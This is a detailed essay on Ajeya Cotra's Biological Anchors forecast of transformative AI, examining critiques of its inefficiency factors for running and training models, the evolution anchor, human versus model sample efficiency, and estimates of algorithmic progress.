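Byrnes's more basic objection is that the estimate of the brain's computation already includes the inefficiency of human technology. Carlsmith's estimate is in FLOP, which forecasters then price using real chips. Byrnes argues that adding a further penalty for human engineering therefore counts the same inefficiency twice.

He illustrates this with energy. If existing hardware performs 5e9 FLOP per joule, a simulated brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s draws 200 kW. A real brain uses 20 W, so the simulation is 4 OOM less efficient. If somebody then added a 3 OOM penalty because human artefacts are generally that much worse than biological ones, the simulation would need 200 MW, 7 OOM more than the brain. That makes no sense, because the first 4 OOM already measured how much worse the human artefact is.

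The figure of 5e9 came from a list of supercomputers and is far too low for the chips that AI developers use. A commenter pointed out that Nvidia's A100 performs over 1e15 low-precision operations per second on 250 W, which makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high. Byrnes largely agreed and added a note to his text. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a published peak of about 2.25e15 FLOP/s on 1,000 W at 16-bit precision, or 2.25e12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, 1e15 FLOP/s takes about 440 W. Real programs rarely get much more than half of a chip's peak, so 1 kW is more realistic.

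| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Power for 1e15 FLOP/s | Power with a further factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer figure used by Byrnes | 5e9 | 200 kW | 200 MW |
| V100, as Christiano rated it | 1.7e11 | 6 kW | 6 MW |
| B200, published peak | 2.25e12 | 440 W | 440 kW |

With the B200, the final figure is 440 kW, which costs $44 an hour at the electricity price Byrnes used. That is more than many people earn, but it no longer looks absurd for a transformative system. The objection, however, depends on whether the extra factor of 1,000 measures something that the first step left out, not on whether the final figure is absurd.

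The energy gap between machines and organs doesn't reliably show how inefficient algorithms are. Suppose that Cotra's range of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude covers everything that makes a machine less efficient than an organ. A machine equal to a brain would then draw between 200 W and 20 kW. On V100s, that much power supplies 3e13 to 3e15 FLOP/s, or 0.03 to 3 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The hardware accounts for the whole gap, leaving none for bad algorithms to explain. On B200s, the same power supplies 4.5e14 to 4.5e16 FLOP/s, so the implied running factor rises to between 0.45 and 45. But better chips don't make algorithms worse, and the factor rises only because the calculation assumes that the total energy gap stays fixed while the hardware's share of it shrinks.

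The best reply on Cotra's behalf is that the survey was meant to measure how good people are at designing things that evolution has also designed, not just the energy efficiency of those designs. A learning algorithm is one more such thing. Carlsmith estimates that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough for a computer that runs the right program. Researchers in 2020 did not have that program, and the one they had might have needed 100 times as much computation to do the same work, on top of whatever energy the chips wasted. Using too many joules per FLOP is a separate problem from using too many FLOP per task, so correcting for both is not double-counting in principle.

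This reply justifies making a correction but doesn't justify its size. The survey is evidence about design skill in general only if its examples resemble algorithm design, and most of them are limited by materials. An artificial heart is heavier than a real one because metal pumps and batteries are heavier than muscle, a constraint that software doesn't face. Even the chip row, which looks most relevant, compares FLOP per watt and so describes only hardware.

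Byrnes also assumed that the brain uses a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks and that researchers will eventually work out what it is. Cotra rejected this assumption. Once researchers had the right algorithm, the penalty for lacking it would disappear, and Byrnes expects the factor to fall well below 1 in that case. The penalty for the neural networks that Cotra was forecasting remains uncertain, and the survey provides little evidence about it.

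### Whether there is a ratio to measure

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects brain-based forecasts of AI altogether. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the essay as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He observes that a brain uses about 20 W, but nobody would predict that advanced AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 W, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either of them does it.

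Yudkowsky replaces the ratio with a curve of unknown shape, in which the computation needed to build an advanced AI falls as its builders' knowledge grows. Biology doesn't show how fast knowledge will grow or how much computation a given amount of it saves. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reached 1e13 operations per second. They reached that speed in 2008, but the hardware plainly wasn't enough to produce strong AI. This account is a little unfair to Moravec, who in his 1988 book gave that date for the hardware in a $10 million supercomputer and expected a $1,000 computer to match it only by 2030.

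Yudkowsky's best evidence against a stable ratio comes from the history of algorithms. If the computation needed for a task halves every two or three years, methods from 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computation. He doubts this very much. In 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computation did not help much because making a network wider gained little and making it deeper didn't work. So for some pairs of methods, no realistic multiplier exists, because the older method stops improving before it reaches the newer one's level.

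Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the length of ships until they are as big as the Moon, and gets 2052. Ships were growing, but size was the wrong thing to measure. Alexander's partial answer is that computation can substitute for knowledge to some extent, because someone with enough of it could rerun evolution or search every possible game of Go. On that view, learning how to build a mind means finding ways to do something already possible with less computation, which Cotra's model counts as algorithmic progress.

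The evidence from animals also gives Cotra's method some support that a comparison of watts lacks. Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, said he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He thought something like this was true of computation. He also saw more reason to expect researchers to come close to the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using power. If he is right, a survey of energy use overstates the correction needed for inefficient algorithms.

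Yudkowsky argued both that we can learn almost nothing about AI from biological estimates and that Cotra's forecast was too late. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy objects that an irrelevant number can't also be a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky concedes there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He considers the method uninformative and has independent reasons to expect AI sooner.

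One of those reasons is that new methods tend to need less computation. He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of an improvement that might undermine Cotra's calculation, though he doubted they would succeed. They are now common. He was less accurate about GPT-style networks, doubting that simply making one brain-sized would take it much beyond GPT-3's level. Models descended from that design have gone far beyond GPT-3, although new training methods contributed a good deal. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that Cotra's assumptions had mostly held up against her contemporaries' challenges.

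### Birds, planes and inefficient designs that work

Even an accurate inefficiency factor may be weak evidence of how hard a problem is. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that building transformative AI will be difficult. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough, human brains would still look as intricate and efficient as they do now, because natural selection would have ruled out the simple version. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would mean more years at risk from predators. Engineers face none of these limits and can make up for a crude design with more hardware.

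Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Planes worked even though they use energy much less efficiently than birds and can't flap, soar for hours like an albatross or take off from a branch. Kokotajlo thought the critical quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and hired a research assistant to collect figures for historical engines. The ratio rose steadily through the 19th century, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. He suggests that the Wright brothers' insight and wind tunnel experiments explain why they flew first, but not why powered flight arrived in that decade.

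The example of flight makes it hard to draw a single factor from Christiano's survey, because the first planes were far less energy-efficient than birds but had about the same power-to-weight ratio. A forecaster in 1890 who knew that power-to-weight ratio was the right measure and assumed a factor of 1 would have done well, while one who added two orders of magnitude because machines are generally worse than animals would have expected flight much too late. But it is hard to know the right measure beforehand. Kokotajlo's candidates for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training, and he regards flight as only weak evidence for them because it is one case. He called for a more thorough study of other cases in which people tried to build something that nature had already built.

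He thinks an argument from the brain's superiority has to show that AI needs the property in question and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computation. He thinks a good case could be made about learning from little data. A machine that took much longer than a person to learn to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and the world would have changed by the time it was any good. But he isn't persuaded, partly because somebody in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about the energy efficiency of flight.

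### Bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of the criticism. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI the way the model describes, by putting a brain-sized network through an enormous amount of trial and error. He expects more gradual development, with narrow systems spreading through the economy and attracting money, data and better ideas. The model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, and unlike a climate model, it isn't meant to account for everything that could change the answer.

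Karnofsky argues that it can show which dates would be surprising. According to Cotra's model, by 2060 somebody will be able to afford training runs for models ten times the size of a brain, on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. Researchers will also have had 40 years to find something better. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if there were no transformative AI by then, and puts the chance at 50%, though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. He puts the chance at 10% or more by 2036 and two in three by 2100.

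This answers a good part of Yudkowsky's objection. An upper bound requires only that one computation-heavy method would work, even if brains and machines use computation differently. If somebody finds a method that needs less computation, AI arrives earlier and the bound still holds. Yudkowsky thought the computation-heavy method probably wouldn't work at all, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing language models was a strong contender, given decades of further work.

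Reading the forecast as a bound also requires an inefficiency factor that is unlikely to be too small. Cotra used a central estimate, 1 OOM for running a model, and treated the resulting date as a rough central estimate too. The top of her range for energy use is 3 OOM. Using 3 OOM instead of 1 delays the date in the horizon hypotheses by nearly 16 years, at the rate effective compute grows around 2050 in her forecast. The later date is a safer bound, but it is less informative about when transformative AI will arrive.

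## The factor for training a model

The training factor applies to the lifetime hypothesis, which multiplies the brain's computation per second by the time a person takes to mature. Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds performs 1e24 FLOP in total, only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Byrnes thinks 30 years is more than necessary, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but halving the time lowers the total by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

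Cotra then settled, "somewhat arbitrarily", on a training factor with a median of about 1,000. This puts the median requirement near 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide gives 1e28, probably because Cotra later removed small requirements, which raises the median.

The distribution around that median has a standard deviation of 5 OOM, which Cotra based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, and a longer tail towards large requirements. With a spread that wide, there is roughly a one in four chance that the training factor is below 1, before allowing for any uncertainty about the brain itself.

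### Why Cotra expected more than a lifetime of computation

The models of 2020 already learned from far more data than a person encounters. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. A person reading three tokens a second would need 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read that many. AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had 200. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra did not expect a more capable one to need much less data.

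She also noted that her tenfold increase for running a model counts almost twice in training. Christiano's survey also supported a larger factor for training, because machines compare worse with organs in manufacturing than in use.

Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about what faces look like, how language is structured and how objects behave. Researchers could try to build these expectations into a model, but finding out how would take trial and error. Without them, the model would need extra training.

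These reasons overlap, because the training factor is the product of two ratios:

training factor = (model's FLOP per subjective second ÷ brain's FLOP/s) × lifetimes of data

Cotra's estimate of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second makes the first ratio 10. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of data make the second 100, and the product is 1,000. Cotra did not derive her figure this way, but model size and data can account for all of it. A lack of inborn knowledge is one reason a model might need so much data, so it should not add a further penalty.

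### Lifetimes of data in later models

Training data has grown greatly since GPT-3. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion. At three tokens a second, reading that much text would take 4,900 lifetimes for DeepSeek's model and 12,000 for Qwen3. Training takes only weeks or months because models process many passages at once.

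Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 to process the token and 4 to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 2.2e10 × 3.6e13, or 4.8e24 FLOP. The table leaves out the smaller amount of computation the two later models used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results.

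| Model | Tokens | Lifetimes of data | Training FLOP | Multiple of 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | none, played games | 10,000 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e11 | 100 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| Base model for R1 (2024) | 1.5e13 | 4,900 | 3.3e24 | 3.3 |
| Largest Qwen3 (2025) | 3.6e13 | 12,000 | 4.8e24 | 4.8 |

Qwen3 was trained on 120 times as much data as GPT-3 but with only about 15 times as much computation. All four models used at most five times the computation of a human lifetime, because they do much less computation per subjective second than a brain does. A model can therefore need thousands of lifetimes of data without a large training factor. However, the last column is not quite a training factor, because none of these models learned to do everything an adult can do.

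Cotra had considered a route like this. She thought the lifetime hypothesis was most likely if a transformative model needed only 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and could learn from data points 1 to 10 seconds long. At three tokens a second, R1 uses about 2e11 FLOP per second, and its base model got feedback after every token. Cotra doubted that so small a model would be enough, because its design would have to be much more efficient than anything natural selection had produced. R1's results in mathematics weaken that doubt but don't resolve it.

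### How much data a person learns from

Cotra's unit counts every second of 32 years, including sleep, as reading time. This is reasonable for comparing computation, because a brain keeps working when there is nothing to read, but it greatly overstates how much language a person learns from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Qwen3's training data is 180,000 times that. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the gap between people and current language models at 5 to 6 OOM in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

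People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this sensory data amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce Qwen3's excess to between 100 and 4,000 times. He doubts that the extra data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. But they still learn a great deal through their other senses, so their intelligence doesn't show that 200 million tokens of language would be enough.

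Making models larger would close only a small part of the gap. Patel bases this on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the researchers estimated the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. When a developer optimally divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would therefore need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula describes one family of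 training methods, so it does not rule out a better method.

Patel also explains why developers can tolerate poor sample efficiency. A person could never finish reading every public code repository to become a competent programmer, but a company can train a model on them once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

### Comparing children and models on similar amounts of language

A model may have been trained on more data than it needed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares two small language models from the Pythia series with children. After training on 3e11 tokens, the models scored 74% and 80% on a grammar test where guessing scores about 50%. A child has encountered roughly 100 million words by age 13, which is 3 to 4 OOM less. But 3e11 tokens was simply the length of the training run, and the models might have done nearly as well with less. The paper treats the comparison as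 illustrative, partly because children learn by interacting with people while the models learned from adult writing.

Researchers can get a fairer comparison by training models on about as much language as a child hears. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) includes tests of binding, the rules for whom a word like "himself" can refer to. Models trained on 10 million words did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. With 100 million words they levelled off at about 75%, while children reach 90% by age six. Either the language children hear contains structure that these models can't use, or something besides statistical learning helps children.

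The gap also depends on the skill. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on word meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. Children can see the objects people are talking about, which transcripts omit, so some of the difference may come from missing information rather than a poor learning method.

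Children also become more efficient learners as they grow. A toddler may hear a common word thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up the name of an unusual animal after hearing it a few times. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this effect using vocabulary checklists that parents filled in for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, later experience is worth no more than earlier experience, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. The estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

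Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a child hears by age three. The models' κ was close to 1, so they showed no acceleration. Frank suggests that acceleration could help explain why children need so much less data than language models. Children's learning may accelerate because memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, and because children use the language they already know to work out what new words mean.

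If a learner can learn how to learn, only its early experience has to be inefficient. Large language models have a similar ability, called in-context learning, which lets them pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters. Forethought considers this much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though less flexible than human learning. Frank points out that it usually appears only after models have seen far more data than a child does. The small GPT-2 models can't show whether learning accelerates at larger scales. The results for children rely on parents' reports of what their children say, which also depend on how well the children can speak.

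### The case for a factor below 1

Byrnes argues for a factor far below 1 by comparing two ways of building a brain-like learner. One is to simulate its neurons, which gives a factor of 1 by definition. The other is to work out what the neurons compute and write a program that computes it directly. He expects this to take much less computation, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

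His example is a central pattern generator, a circuit of neurons that produces a rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons that send a wave of activity round and round. A programmer could replace them all with one line of code:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. Carlsmith's central estimate works out to 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, so 30 neurons would take 3e5 FLOP/s. Calculating a sine takes perhaps 20 operations, so doing it 100 times a second would take 2,000 FLOP/s, about 1/150 of what simulating the neurons would take.

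Chips also allow methods that brains can't use. Byrnes estimates that chips are about 7 orders of magnitude faster than neurons. A chip can simulate many neurons by updating them one after another, but neurons can't carry out a long sequence of steps as quickly as a chip.

A rhythm is unusually easy to replace with a formula. No formula can replace knowledge of chemistry or French, and a brain has to store a great deal of such knowledge. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that storing it takes much less space than the number of synapses suggests. He estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. He concludes that one gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and has since guessed that it could be enough for training too. A card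 performing 1e14 FLOP/s for a year does about 3e21 FLOP, which would mean a training factor of 0.003.

The argument that training would take little compute depends on Byrnes's assumption that researchers will discover a learning algorithm unlike today's neural networks. Byrnes also assumes that this algorithm is the key to human intelligence, that people could understand it, and that they will use it to build TAI. Byrnes made these assumptions for the sake of argument and did not entirely believe them.

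On these assumptions, a machine could learn from about as much data as a person does, so Cotra's evidence from GPT-3 and AlphaStar would not apply. Byrnes thought there was a better than 25% chance that training would then cost less than $10 million, although the first rough versions of the algorithm might be less efficient.

Byrnes and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about which algorithm researchers will use. Byrnes's machine needs about one lifetime of data and uses less computation per subjective second than a brain. Combining Cotra's estimate for running a model with GPT-3's data gives a machine that needs 100 lifetimes of data and uses ten times the brain's computation per subjective second. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models needed thousands of lifetimes of data but used less than a thousandth of the brain's computation per subjective second, even during training. Their low total training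 computation is some evidence against a factor of 1,000, but it isn't evidence for Byrnes's view that machines can match human sample efficiency.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how far the factor could fall. It starts from a projection that a future GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP to train, 5 OOM more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. This figure is an extrapolation from earlier models, made before OpenAI released models with that name. If the trained model did as much with each FLOP as a brain does, its training factor would be 100,000, and training could become 5 OOM more efficient before it matched human learning.

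Forethought thinks another 4 to 10 OOM of improvement may be possible beyond the first 5, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. The total is then 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12. The further 4 to 10 OOM imply that the training factor could eventually fall to between 1e-4 and 1e-10. The first 5 OOM depend heavily on the projected budget, because a developer who spent ten times as much would seem to have ten times as much room for improvement unless the model was also more capable. The rest is speculative, and Forethought describes the whole estimate as a rough research note.

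There is also little evidence about how quickly machines are approaching human sample efficiency. Patel thinks most recent progress came from more and better data, and Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Forethought still expects machines to match people's sample efficiency eventually, through better training algorithms, in-context learning, synthetic data or an entirely new approach. But it assumes that AI systems will first speed up AI research enormously.

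### How much of evolution's work to count

A common objection to the lifetime figure is that people don't start from nothing. On this view, evolution did the equivalent of a model's training on trillions of tokens, and childhood is only the final stage of training. Comparing a whole training run with 1e24 FLOP would then be misleading.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. His figure is too high, because the genome's 3 billion letters need only two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total, which is the figure Cotra used. Evolution probably contributed something more like the settings of a learning algorithm and the goals it learns to pursue, while the connections form during life. Patel adds that even if evolution explains why a new model needs so much text, it doesn't explain why a trained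 one still needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn another skill.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much computation evolution needed to find that information, because a short program can be extremely hard to discover. But this search does not belong in a comparison with a single training run, because Cotra's training requirement leaves out the research that produces a machine's learning algorithm. Counting evolution's search but not the human research would overstate how much computation the brain requires.

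Inborn knowledge is different, because a model without it has to learn it during training. The genome holds at most 6e9 bits, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-3's training data would contain 50 times as much information even at one bit per token, and people with this inborn knowledge wrote most of it. A lack of information is therefore unlikely to be the problem, although a model may need a great many examples to extract it. This supports some increase over the lifetime figure, as Cotra argued, but doesn't show how large the increase should be.

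### Why Cotra left the evolution hypothesis uncorrected

The evolution hypothesis covers the possibility that researchers can't discover a good learning algorithm by thinking about it and may have to search for one as evolution did. Cotra left its central value at 1e41 FLOP, a correction factor of 1, although she thought people could search more efficiently than natural selection. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on how many are needed for the search. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and researchers could design cleaner ones. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated game, and its entire training run used about as much computation as our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a hundredth of a second.

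She left the figure alone partly to keep the report simple, as she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She may also have underestimated evolution's computation by ignoring the cells that came before neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA in very simple animals. Leaving out the expected savings was a rough way to compensate.

Lowering the figure by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon hypothesis. That seemed wrong to Cotra, because under the evolution hypothesis researchers' search methods are less efficient than those used to train neural networks. Finally, she expected some researchers to argue for more than 1e41 FLOP, and wanted the hypothesis to represent their view. Her distribution still allows for savings, because it has a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller requirements.

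*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the main criticisms of this estimate. Several critics objected that Cotra counted the compute needed to simulate the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. The compute needed for the environment depends on the detail required. Nuño Sempere's estimates start at 5e27 FLOP, which is negligible next to the total of 1e41, while simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 1e60 FLOP. Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s comes to 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, so the simulated environment could be fairly detailed before it needed more compute than the animals.

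Another criticism is that evolution may have produced intelligence unusually quickly on Earth. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history may not be typical. Ege Erdil estimated that this could add as much as 6 orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt preferred an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP, which they calculated by converting energy from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of the human body. They can't have counted all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7e17 W, because over 1e16 seconds, at the body's rate of roughly 1e13 FLOP per joule, that would give about 2e46 FLOP. Their figure is better understood as another rough estimate than a firm limit.

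These disagreements have little effect on Cotra's median date. She gives the evolution hypothesis a weight of only 10%, and even a central value of 1e37 FLOP would be well above the 2e35 FLOP of effective compute she forecasts will be available around 2050.

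## How fast the factor shrinks

Cotra's inefficiency factors describe the algorithms of 2020, and they fall as researchers find methods that need less computation. An error in the factors shifts a forecast by decades if they fall slowly, but by only a year or two if they fall quickly.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a test and a score, finding the training run that reached that score with the fewest FLOP at each date, and calculating how fast the required FLOP falls. Cheaper chips don't affect the result, because researchers count operations, not dollars.

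When Cotra wrote her report, the main evidence came from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The most efficient, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, which means the required computation halved about every 16 months over seven years. They also reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

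Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years for most of her hypotheses. Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasons. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, and many researchers were working directly to improve that score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total compute required halved. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction.

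She gave the lifetime hypothesis the slowest rate, a halving every 3.5 years, and capped the total improvement by 2100 at a factor of 100. With that cap, a training factor of 1,000 in 2020 would still be 10 in 2100.

### Newer estimates

Studies of language models have found faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 study's central estimate was that after 8.4 months a model needed only half as much computation to perform equally well, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate works out to a little under a threefold reduction each year. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image recognition found a halving every 9 months, but its interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez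 and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the paper attributes about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. This suggests that the running factor and the training factor are shrinking at roughly the same rate, although developers can train a smaller model for longer, which uses more compute in training but less in running.

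Some recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. It also includes gains from better data, so calling it "algorithmic" progress is slightly misleading.

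Ho describes two ways of making such estimates. The simpler one takes the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation, plots them over time and fits a line. Often only a few models can be plotted, so the results can be absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from different tests on a common scale, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, a year would bring a 240-million-fold improvement. The paper's main method gives a sixfold improvement a year.

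The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computation and date. The 2024 study did this, but it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho accepts an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill and two colleagues nevertheless estimated a growth rate of threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold.

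The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability halves every two months. But matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training computation. These savings depend on the larger model already existing, so they don't show how much less computation a new level of capability would take. A forecast of the first transformative model should therefore use a lower rate.

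*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates progress at about 4.5-fold a year. Progress has probably been several-fold a year, but the evidence is too poor to choose confidently between threefold and tenfold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Using a single annual rate also means assuming that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the 2024 study's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

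They first trained small language models with and without particular improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting parameters or representing each word's position in a sentence. Most of these saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the network design common in language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

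Most of the rest seems to come from one change that matters more in larger runs. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. At a fairly poor level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer, but at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1e22 FLOP, and multiplied three gains:

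352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

That is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. It leaves a 6.5-fold gap with the earlier estimate, which better data might explain. For a small training run of 1e16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only twentyfold.

The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, so a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP. Still, the result raises a problem for applying the historical rate to Cotra's forecast. Her requirements assume 2020 algorithms, and the Transformer was already standard by then, so its 352-fold advantage over the LSTM can't reduce them. Without that advantage, the calculation leaves a gain of about 10, some of which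 also came before 2020.

Gundlach and colleagues show, using a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A threefold annual rate measured from 2012 therefore doesn't establish the same rate from 2020. Progress since 2020 may still have been fast, because these experiments did not measure gains from better data or from training models to reason. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent improvement.

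Some inventions could instead help more at larger scales. A transformative training run in Cotra's model is many orders of magnitude larger than any run from 2023, so such an invention could save far more compute there than researchers have measured so far. They might also overlook it, because it could look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment.

### How long a factor of 1,000 lasts

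If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, an inefficiency factor of X takes log(X) ÷ log(g) years to fall to 1. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten halvings, so it takes 20 to 30 years to fall to 1 at Cotra's usual rate of one halving every two to three years. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, it takes 6.3 years.

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Years to remove a factor of 10 | Years to remove a factor of 1,000 |
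|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, halving every 3 years | 1.26-fold | 10 | 30 |
| Cotra, halving every 2 years | 1.41-fold | 6.6 | 20 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68-fold | 4.4 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
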